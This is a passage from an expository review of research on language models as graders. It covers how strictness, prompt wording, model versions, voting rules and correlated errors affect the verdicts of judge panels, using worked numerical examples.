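Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared models with people on hate speech. They used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that separates a rater's strictness from the difficulty of the material:

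log-odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − the rater's threshold − the step between the two ratings

All nine models in the main comparison had lower thresholds than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Across a wider set of 33 models, thresholds sometimes differed greatly even between models from the same company. More capable models tended to have higher thresholds, but with a correlation of 0.52, capability explained only just over a quarter of the variation.

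A model's strictness on one task doesn't reliably predict its strictness on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of Sunkavalli's graders on the Brazilian essays but only the sixth strictest of 11 on the English ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient grader of the Brazilian essays, marked the English essays an average of 19% of the scale below the human marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest on the English essays, at 31% below, but gave slightly too many points on Zhu's science checklists. A model can be lenient when checking whether a point is present and strict when marking an essay, which requires a view of what a good essay is.

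### The wording of the prompt

The evidence that prompt wording affects strictness is also strong, because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the model and the items fixed. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) tested small prompt edits of the kind a teacher might make. Two people had marked each of 570 students on a computer vision exam worth 35 points, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers measured each model's average error against the mean of the two human totals.

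Their default prompt described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". Other versions replaced that sentence with a short "strict", "rigorous", "exacting" or "lenient" preamble. These are the average errors, in points, for some of the models:

| Model | Default | Rigorous | Exacting | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.78 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 3.92 | 4.58 | 5.75 |
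| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 2.74 | 3.72 | 9.66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5.66 | 7.29 | 11.29 | 21.02 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 6.15 | 7.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 10.31 | 6.89 | 26.04 |

The average student earned about 26 points, so a model with an error of 26 gave almost everyone zero. With the strict preamble, 14 of the 17 open models had errors of 8 points or more, about three times the gap between the two human markers. The closed models' errors rose less, from 1.86 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5. The two largest open models also avoided large increases, but across all the open models, size didn't predict how much the error grew.

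The strict preamble affected Mistral-Small-24B through two instructions that the rigorous and exacting preambles lacked, not through its description of the grader as "harsh". One instruction was to give the lowest defensible score to any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric. The other was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Mistral-Small-24B's error was still 25.05 when the researchers kept both instructions but changed "harsh" to "fair", and it was 4.23 when they added "harsh" to the default prompt without the instructions. The ban on partial credit was enough by itself to make Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B stop giving marks.

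That ban contradicts the rubric, which awards partial credit. Both human markers gave one student's answer 12 out of 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B credited the same answer with 10 points in its written comments but scored it 0. Such mismatches suggest that some models followed the rubric in their comments and the ban in their scores. However, when the researchers removed the rubric's breakdown of points, which should have eased the conflict, error rose for all five models they tried this on, and they do not establish the mechanism.

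A stricter or more lenient prompt can also reduce the error if it offsets a model's existing bias. With the default prompt, GPT-5.4 marked the computer vision exam 4.45 points too low on average, and the lenient preamble cut its error from 4.69 to 2.69. On a second exam, in machine learning and worth about 65 points, the same preamble raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30, so testing the preamble on only one exam would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The strict preamble helped 7 of the 17 open models on the machine learning exam, because nearly all 17 had been marking it too generously.

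Fine-tuning can remove most of this sensitivity. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams. After that, the strict, rigorous and exacting preambles raised the models' errors by at most 0.32 points.

The worked examples in a prompt can also change a grader's strictness, even when the prompt has no instructions about strictness. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples given to a grader that judged answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the grader's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human rate. When the same share showed rejected answers, it was within 1.5 points of the human rate. Whichever examples it was given, the grader agreed only weakly with people, so the experiment is better evidence about leniency than about accuracy. In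 *UDHRBench*, adding examples made Fanar, a lenient grader, less lenient. It missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without examples, and about five with them.

Even rewording a rubric can change which graders seem strict. Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics and compared how the models ranked by strictness before and after. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric but only 0.56 for the English one, where 1 means the same order. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by nearly half.

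### New versions of a model

Sunkavalli's 12 models included five pairs in which one was a later version or generation of the other. The newer model's average mark on the Brazilian essays differed from the older one's in every case:

| Change of version | Shift in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
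| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sunkavalli tested whether these shifts could be due to chance. If two versions were equally strict, the marks they gave an essay would be interchangeable. Sunkavalli therefore swapped the marks at random many times, each time recording the largest shift in any of the five pairs. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the shifts recorded from random swapping.

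The shifts had no common direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the second would have seemed 133 points worse, or about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks. Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change strictness without changing weighted kappa, a standard agreement score, but kappa also changed in four of the five pairs. Tracking kappa would therefore have revealed most of the changes, but not their direction or size. Re-marking a fixed set of essays shows both.

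The study ran all the models on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so it can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that runs them. Whichever changed, the effect on the marks is the same for someone who uses a hosted grader. Users may also have no choice about when to switch models, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

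### Ambiguous items

Graders seem to differ most on items that leave room for interpretation, but this is hard to test fairly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that 47 ambiguous items, 8% of their answer-checking set, accounted for 79% of the errors. Two graders that differed only in their model disagreed on 36.5% of these items, compared with 4.1% of the whole set. But they defined an item as ambiguous when fewer than 90% of the graders agreed on it, so the graders were bound to disagree more on those items.

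Their rating tasks give a fairer comparison because the evidence of ambiguity comes from people, who agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment. Changing one feature of a grader, such as its model, prompt or scale, moved its average toxicity rating by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 28% of comparisons, but moved its average sentiment rating that much in only 3%. Part of the difference comes from the −3 to 3 scale. Graders using it rated toxicity too high, perhaps because they treated the midpoint, zero, as "neutral" rather than moderately toxic.

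Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when six models scored the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models were consistent across the scales when judging how similar two sentences were, but much less consistent when judging the quality of summaries and open-ended answers. These tasks differ in more than their ambiguity, so neither comparison proves that ambiguity is the cause.

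Strictness can also depend on what the grader must judge. All nine of Sachdeva and Boudol's main models called comments hate speech more readily than their other ratings would predict, but they were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Their thresholds also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

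### Favour toward a related model

Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient grader in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answer-checking task, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 600 answers. The researchers suggest that it may have favoured a related model's answers. This is plausible, because Verga and colleagues had earlier found that graders inflated the scores they gave their own answers. But with answers from only one model, the experiment can't distinguish favouritism from leniency toward every model. A proper test would have Gemini 3.7 Flash and graders from other companies judge answers of known quality from several companies' models, and check whether Gemini 3.7 Flash's extra leniency compared with the other graders is greater for Gemini's answers than for the rest.

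## What does one lenient or strict member do to a panel?

The effect is easiest to see in a majority of three where one grader always votes the same way. If that grader passes everything, an item needs only one more pass, so the rule becomes "either of the other two". If it fails everything, the item needs both of the other votes. With B and C as the other two graders and independent errors, the results on the set of 1,000 items are:

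| Third member | What B and C must do | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Pass rate | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | Either passes | 0.97 | 0.24 | 67.8% | 88.6% |
| Grader A | Both pass, or one passes and A agrees | 0.963 | 0.125 | 62.8% | 92.8% |
| Always fails | Both pass | 0.63 | 0.01 | 38.2% | 77.4% |

The grader that passes everything carries no information, but its panel is still right more often than B alone (86%), because C passes some of the acceptable items that B fails. The panel with the always-failing grader is right less often than C alone (80%), because C already fails 30% of the acceptable items and the panel fails more of them by also requiring B's vote.

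The third grader matters only where B and C disagree. B and C both pass 63% of the acceptable items and split on another 34%. They both pass 1% of the unacceptable items and split on 23%. If the third grader's errors are independent of theirs and it has a true-pass rate of t and a false-pass rate of f, the panel's rates are:

true-pass rate = 0.63 + 0.34t

false-pass rate = 0.01 + 0.23f

The panel's pass rate stays between 38.2% and 67.8%, however extreme the third grader is. The median of three scores is limited in the same way. If one grader always gives the top mark, the median is the higher of the other two marks, and if it always gives the bottom mark, the median is the lower.

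### Swapping one grader for another

Suppose grader D, which has the same error rates as A but makes its errors independently, replaces the strict grader C. A and D agree to pass 25% of the unacceptable items and split on another 50%, of which B passes a fifth. The panel's false-pass rate is therefore 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.35, up from 0.125. Its true-pass rate rises from 0.963 to 0.996, and its overall pass rate rises from 62.8% to 73.7% on the same items. Someone who made this swap between testing an old model and a new one would see the pass rate rise by 11 points even if the two models were equally good.

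The new panel makes about 3 wrongful fails instead of 22, but 140 false passes instead of 50. It is right on 85.7% of the items, slightly less than B alone. But which panel is more accurate depends on the base rate. If 900 of the 1,000 items were acceptable, the panel with D would be right 96.1% of the time and the panel with C 95.4%.

Swapping in a stricter grader does less damage here. If a second grader with C's error rates replaced A, the pass rate would fall to 52.9%, with 79 wrongful fails and 9 false passes, and the panel would be right on 91.2% of items.

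These results depend heavily on the graders being independent. Suppose instead that the graders all gave an item the same inner score and differed only in their cutoffs. A would then pass everything B passes, and B would pass everything C passes, so a majority of the three would always match B. Making C stricter would not change the majority's verdicts. But if D replaced C, two graders would share A's low cutoff, so the majority would always match A and the pass rate would rise from 62% to 78.8%. More generally, a k-of-n rule with such graders always gives the verdict of the k-th most lenient one.

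### When one vote decides

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the panel's decision. Yang Shu proves in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* that replacing one vote in an odd panel can change the decision only when the margin is a single vote, however good or bad the replacement is. If s of k graders pass an item, this condition is |2s − k| = 1. With seven graders, for example, an item needs four passes. Replacing one vote changes the number of passes by at most one, so the decision can change only if three or four graders passed the item.

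On a panel with an even number of graders, the tie rule determines which close verdicts one vote can change. If ties fail, a panel of six needs four passes. One changed vote can turn a 3–3 tie into a pass or a 4–2 pass into a failing tie, but it can't change a 2–4 fail, because one more pass only makes a tie. If ties pass, one changed vote can reverse a 2–4 fail but not a 4–2 pass.

Political scientists measure voting power in a related way. *Voting in the European Union* explains that the Banzhaf index, which Penrose had already defined in 1946, is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which a member is pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the outcome. In a three-member panel that decides by majority, the other two members can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so each member has an index of one half. The index measures potential power, because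 it treats every combination as equally likely. With the error rates of A, B and C, A is pivotal on 29.6% of the items, B on 38.5% and C on 27.0%. B is pivotal most often because A and C, the most lenient and the strictest, disagree most often.

The panel that graded answers about office documents shows the same pattern. Shaik and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. They then removed each grader in turn and counted how often the other two disagreed:

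| Grader removed | Its pass rate | Other two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 11.1% |

These disagreement rates also show how often each grader was outvoted. The three rates sum to 47.1%, and every 2–1 vote counts in two of them, so the panel split on half that, or about 23.6% of the claims. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0%, so GPT-5.4 was outvoted on only about 1.6%. Gemini was outvoted on about 12.5% and Claude on about 9.6%. The panel's verdict differs from GPT-5.4's only when GPT-5.4 is outvoted, so their pass rates must be within about 1.6 points of each other.

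Depending on the replacement, replacing GPT-5.4 could put the panel's pass rate anywhere from about 41% to about 64%. The lower figure is the share of claims that both Claude and Gemini passed, and the higher is the share that at least one of them passed. Replacing Gemini with a stricter grader could lower the pass rate by slightly more than two points at most, because Gemini already fails most of the claims on which Claude and GPT-5.4 disagree. This comparison is only between graders, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.4's standard is right.

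### Changes that the pass rate hides

When D replaces C in the running example, 121 verdicts change, 115 of them from fail to pass, so most of the change shows up in the pass rate. Much less can show up if the graders disagree in both directions, because the changes partly cancel out. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested AI graders that decide whether actions in a wargame succeed. The graders set a difficulty for each of 378 actions, and a die roll, kept the same for every grader, then settled the outcome. In one version, the graders could adjust a starting difficulty set by the rules. Claude Opus 5 passed 265 actions and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 279, a difference of 14, but they disagreed on about 30.

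Strictness explains only part of the disagreement between graders. When the graders set the difficulty themselves, switching between Opus 5 and Gemini changed 17.5% of the outcomes, but simply rerunning Opus 5 changed 15.9% and rerunning Gemini changed 13.5%.

The same experiment tested a panel of four models, which took the median of their difficulties. Dropping one member changed 3.8% of the outcomes, while replacing a sole grader, in the version with adjustable rules, changed 7.9%. The panel looks about half as dependent on any one model, but the comparison favors the panel. Dropping a member reuses the other members' rulings, while replacing a sole grader also adds random variation between runs. Two identical graders would have disagreed on about 4.4% of the outcomes, so only about 3.3 points of the change came from the replacement itself.

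A grader can also be lenient toward only some items, such as those from its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated this from general differences in quality by having graders from four families of open models compare answers from all four. Every family's answers got more support from its own grader than from the other three, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The choice of panel members changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a reference panel balanced by family.

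These graders picked a different winner on 55.4% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places, which was a bigger problem than favouritism. Awuni and colleagues also excluded a fifth model, Falcon 40B. It called 88.5% of the comparisons ties, against an average of 3.4% for the others, so it was close to a grader that always votes the same way.

### A panel with many strict members

Shu's main experiment shows what happens when strict graders outnumber lenient ones. Seven models wrote 3,241 solutions to 463 programming problems, and seven different models judged the code without seeing it run. By the reference labels, which came from running a full set of tests, 19.6% of the solutions were wrong. The graders rejected between 10.5% and 52.6%. The true-pass and false-pass rates in this table follow from each grader's rejection rate and accuracy:

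| Grader | Rejects | Accuracy | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-Turbo | 10.5% | 87.2% | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.5% | 80.4% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-max | 29.2% | 72.8% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 73.7% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 64.2% | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
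| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The majority vote was right on 82.4% of the solutions, compared with 87.2% for GLM-5-Turbo alone. GLM-5-Turbo was the only member to beat the 80.4% that a grader would have scored by passing everything. Its lead comes partly from applying a lenient standard to a set in which four in five solutions were correct. The panel's true-pass and false-pass rates work out at about 0.88 and 0.42, so its discrimination, 0.47, is slightly higher than any member's. GLM-5-Turbo still has a higher Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between verdicts and reference labels) than the panel, 0.54 compared with about 0.46.

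The panel decided 525 solutions, or 16.2%, by four votes to three. On these close votes, it failed 33.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 7.5% on all other votes. Some increase is unavoidable, because a correct solution reaches a close vote only if at least three graders wrongly fail it. The false-pass rate rose less steeply, from 39.1% to 53.6%. Shu attributes part of this imbalance to the panel having more strict graders with weak discrimination than lenient ones, so that the strict graders' shared tendency to fail correct code often decided the close votes. Because the panel had only seven graders, Shu doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

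One close vote involved a program that counts the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The program correctly returned 1 when n was 1 and 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² otherwise. Three graders confirmed it, but four voted against it, including Qwen3-max, which made a mistake in its own derivation.

Shu then replaced one grader with a partial test run, which passed a solution if it passed roughly the first fifth of its tests. This run could never fail a solution that passed the full set, so it acted as a very lenient grader, with a true-pass rate of 1 and a false-pass rate of about 0.63. It raised the panel's accuracy to between 82.6% and 85.4%, depending on which grader it replaced. D's leniency hurt the panel of A, B and C, but the test run's leniency helped Shu's panel because that panel had been failing too much good code.

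All of the gain came from the 4–3 votes, as the proof requires. When Shu formed panels of six by dropping each grader in turn, counting ties as fails, the test run raised accuracy by 30.1 points on ties and 0.8 points on 4–2 passes. It made no difference to solutions that had failed 2–4. Replacing one grader in a panel of seven can also correct only some of its errors, because 370 of the 569 were not on close votes.

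### A panel of mostly lenient members

Jain and colleagues' 14 graders had the opposite problem. Most of them missed the bulk of the invalid feedback on student programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strict, but it had one vote among many lenient ones, and the panel caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback by majority vote.

Voting can strengthen a tendency that most members share. In a fact-checking test from *Cherry-pick Override*, a single grader gave a definite answer in 84.0% of the cases where the evidence conflicted, and a majority vote of three graders did so in 88.7%. On a second dataset, voting had no clear effect.

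Jain and colleagues' other rule, a veto that rejects feedback after four "invalid" votes, gives the stricter graders more influence. If the graders differed only in their cutoffs, this rule would match the fourth-strictest grader's verdict. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. No veto could have caught everything, because at least a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders. Letting any single grader veto would have caught most of the rest, but only about 58% of the valid feedback was judged valid by all 14 graders.

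Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They had human labels for six models and judged each voting rule by its largest error on any of them. After they repaired many of the missing verdicts, that error was 4.8 percentage points for the majority and 2.8 for the veto. The study's project page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, instead compares the veto's 2.8 points with 14.8 for the majority. But the 14.8 dates from before the repair, so most of that 12-point difference comes from cleaner data rather than the veto.

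The 2.8-point figure may be optimistic. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a veto of four requires labelled data, and they report no separate test set for this figure. They appear to have picked the best veto size using the same six models they scored it on. In an appendix, the veto's largest error on held-out models is 4.4 points, without the repairs. Their regression method, which estimates each grader's error rates and corrects for them, did better than any vote.

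The veto's small error also depends on most of the feedback being valid. If 925 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were valid, a panel with the veto's overall error rates would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52. These errors nearly cancel, so the panel would report 93.5% as valid, one percentage point too high. If only 500 were valid, the same panel would report 82%. A veto of four is therefore unsuitable for a model whose work is much worse.

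The graders were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's strongest models. Not every panel is lenient, either. In July 2026, six of Shu's seven graders rejected more code than was actually wrong, although their task was different.

### Missing verdicts as extra strict or lenient votes

A grader that returns no usable verdict on an item acts like a constant grader, failing the item under Jain and colleagues' majority rule and passing it under their veto. The way a rule is written can therefore matter as much as the number of votes it requires. With complete data, requiring 10 "valid" votes out of 14 is the same as letting any five graders veto. Jain and colleagues found that requiring 10 valid votes did worse than their veto of four, which they blamed on counting missing verdicts as "invalid"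 in a set where few items were invalid. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini tended to fail to return a usable verdict more often than large ones such as Claude Opus 3, so the choice of graders also affects how many votes are filled in by default.

Kohli replaced each unreadable verdict with an effectively random label to avoid favoring either outcome. These labels add votes with no information, but that hardly mattered in Kohli's case because fewer than 0.1% of the verdicts were unreadable. At Jain and colleagues' original rate of 9.7%, random labels would have added "invalid" votes to much of the valid feedback.

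## Does agreement among graders mean they are right?

Agreement among graders is strong evidence that they are right when they make mistakes independently, but much weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Two graders that both pass a bad answer count as agreeing, just as they would if the answer were good. Evaluators often rely on agreement anyway because they can measure it without reference labels.

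### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Some of it comes from chance. Two graders that each passed 80% of the items at random would agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the chance part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement that two graders with the same pass rates would reach if neither looked at the items.

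Take A and D, the two lenient graders from the running example, whose errors are independent. They agree on an acceptable item with probability 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961 and on an unacceptable one with probability 0.5, which makes 77.6% over the whole set. Each passes 78.8% of the items, so chance agreement is 0.788² + 0.212² = 66.6%, and kappa is 0.33. The same sums for other pairs give this table:

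| Pair | Percent agreement | Kappa | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D (both lenient) | 77.6% | 0.33 | 87.1% |
| A and B | 73.0% | 0.37 | 94.4% |
| B and C | 70.4% | 0.42 | 96.9% |
| A and C (lenient and strict) | 61.5% | 0.28 | 97.8% |

Shared leniency can make graders agree more often without making them more reliable. A and D agree most often, but their shared verdicts are the least reliable, because 100 of the 400 unacceptable items pass both graders, compared with only 10 for A and C. Kappa does better than percent agreement, since it ranks the pair of B and C, the two most accurate graders, highest. But anyone using either statistic to choose a partner for A would pick D over C, even though C is right slightly more often (80% of items against 78.8%).

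Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders, to missing verdicts and to scores:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the graders' pooled verdicts, so a difference in leniency lowers alpha more than kappa. For graders A and C, alpha is 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.667 are too low for even tentative conclusions.

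Judging a panel by its agreement can mislead in both directions. The panel of A, B and C has an alpha of only 0.33, yet its majority is right on 92.8% of the items. Replacing the strict C with the lenient D raises alpha slightly, to 0.35, and average percent agreement from 68.3% to 74.6%, but lowers the majority's accuracy to 85.7%.

### Error correlation and effective votes

To find out whether graders share their mistakes, an evaluator needs reference labels. For each grader, write 1 for every wrong verdict and 0 for every right one. The error correlation of two graders, φ ("phi"), is the ordinary correlation between these two lists. If the graders are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the items, then

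φ = (share on which both are wrong − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

A and D are both wrong on 10.0% of the items, compared with the 4.5% expected if their errors were independent, so the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.33. Leniency alone produces this correlation, because A and D make nearly all their errors on unacceptable items, and among those items their errors are independent. For A and C, φ is −0.18, because A's errors are mostly false passes and C's are mostly wrongful fails.

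Error correlation determines how much a panel gains from each extra grader. Suppose the errors of n graders all have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, φ. The sum of their errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)φσ², so the average has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)φ] / n

The average of m independent graders has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

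effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)φ]

Nine graders count as nine independent votes when φ is 0, but as only one when φ is 1. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ. When φ is 0.4, that limit is 2.5 votes, so adding more graders cannot reduce the panel's error below a certain level.

With each panel's average φ, the formula gives 3.3 effective votes for A, B and C, and 2.3 for A, B and D. The first figure is slightly more than three because a lenient and a strict grader partly cancel each other's errors. The formula does not account for how accurate the graders are, so two effective votes from good graders can be better than nine from poor ones.

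### Nine graders worth about two votes

In May 2026, Kohli measured error correlation among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither; they did not grade other models' work. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already chosen a label, and the most common choice served as the reference label.

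The average pairwise correlation (φ) was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6. Groups of five graders were already equivalent to 1.96 votes on average. The panel's most common answer was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader, Qwen3-32B.

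Kohli then simulated a panel whose members made errors independently, but at the same rates as the real graders for each label and each of three difficulty levels. This panel was right about 94% of the time. Because the simulation kept the error rates for each label, the kind of correlation that A and D have cannot explain the 22-point gap. The real graders must also have tended to fail on the same individual items.

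All nine graders gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them. Independent graders who all agreed would have been right on about 99.98%. On 51 items all nine graders were wrong, and on 29 of these they gave the same wrong answer.

The result held on three more datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. RewardBench is the closest to ordinary grading, since the task is to choose the better of two chatbot responses.

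| Set | φ | Effective votes | Panel right | Best grader right | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the main figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

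Choosing graders from different companies made them only slightly less correlated. The average φ was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a φ of 0.60. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and dropping any one of five other graders also raised it. Weighting the graders by accuracy recovered almost none of the shortfall.

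### Are ambiguous items to blame?

Many of these "errors" may not be errors. If 45 people out of 100 choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that all prefer the second will all count as wrong. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, and 36 of the 51 items that every model got wrong came from that third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the reference label.

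Ambiguity explains some of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30 instead of 0.39 but is still far from nine votes. RewardBench, whose reference labels are fixed and don't come from a crowd vote, had the highest φ of the four sets.

Kohli also compared the models with people. Ten human labels per item amounted to 5.8 effective votes in the main test, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The main-test figure implies a φ of about 0.08, so ambiguity alone seems to create much less correlation than the models showed.

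The comparison favors people in one respect, though, because the reference label is the majority view of the same people. If models as a group read "contradiction" more broadly than people do, the difference counts as an error shared by all the models, but not as a human error. In about half of the items that all nine models got wrong, the models applied "contradiction" too readily. The human figure is also simulated by drawing labels at random from each item's pool, rather than by following ten people across all the items.

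Code avoids the ambiguity of crowd labels, because running it shows whether it works. In Shu's panel of seven code graders, the majority was right on 82.4% of the solutions. If the graders had the same true-pass and false-pass rates but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 91%. This 9-point shortfall is smaller than in Kohli's main test but similar to those on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, and ambiguous labels can't explain it.

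Shared errors also persist in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The graders were tested on nine sets of human-labelled work, such as essays and chatbot replies. On all seven sets that used rating scales, they agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, agreement averaged 0.66 among the graders and 0.31 between graders and labels, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Every grader had fewer exact matches with the HelpSteer2 labels than a constant guess did.

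Such a gap could come from noisy labels or from shared strictness, since all these graders gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets. To account for shared strictness, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors on these sets and checked how often the three language models gave the same wrong answer. They did so in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and label. Ambiguity is harder to rule out, because in the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

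### What unanimity predicts

Unanimous verdicts are still more reliable than split ones. In Kohli's main test, accuracy was 90.9% when all nine graders agreed and 63.1% when any of them differed.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, found an even wider gap. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents act safely in tasks such as managing files or making purchases. To check the grading, they had five models label 243 responses by answering one of three questions about each: how clearly the agent had recognised a risk, what kind of action it had taken, or whether the action was safe. Three people answered the same question about each response without seeing the models' labels.

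| Five graders' labels | Items | Panel right | Individual graders right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 86 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| One label in the lead | 140 | 63.6% | 44.3% to 60.7% |
| Tied | 17 | No verdict | 23.5% to 64.7% |

The number of possible labels may explain part of this pattern. The question about risk had four labels and the question about actions had six, so graders that were wrong could easily have chosen different wrong labels. But the pattern also held for the safety question, which had only two labels. The panel was right on 37 of the 38 unanimous items for that question and 29 of the 46 others.

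The 97.7% comes from 84 of 86 items, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 99%. Shang and colleagues also dropped eight responses that lacked a single defensible label, and a unanimous panel might well have been wrong on such responses. They chose the sample to include many split votes, so it doesn't show how often a panel would be unanimous in ordinary use.

Models share even fewer errors when they solve problems with objective answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems. They were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions, and the paper counts four of those as genuine shared errors. In one of these four, all the models treated an accelerating phase the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

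These models were answering questions rather than grading answers. When a problem has many possible wrong answers, agreement on one answer is informative because careless mistakes tend to produce different answers, but on a pass/fail question, any two graders that are both wrong must agree.

At the other extreme, graders can agree because they share assumptions about something they can't check. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Kappa between graders that differed in model or prompt was three to four times as high as kappa between either grader and the real results. On the 21% of tests where the repeated votes of two different models were all unanimous, kappa with the real results was still only 0.39.

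The same paper estimates that 16 votes amounted to only 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes. This figure isn't comparable with Kohli's because it is based on the correlation between votes, not between errors. Graders who made no errors would also have perfectly correlated votes.

### Beating the average grader but losing to the best

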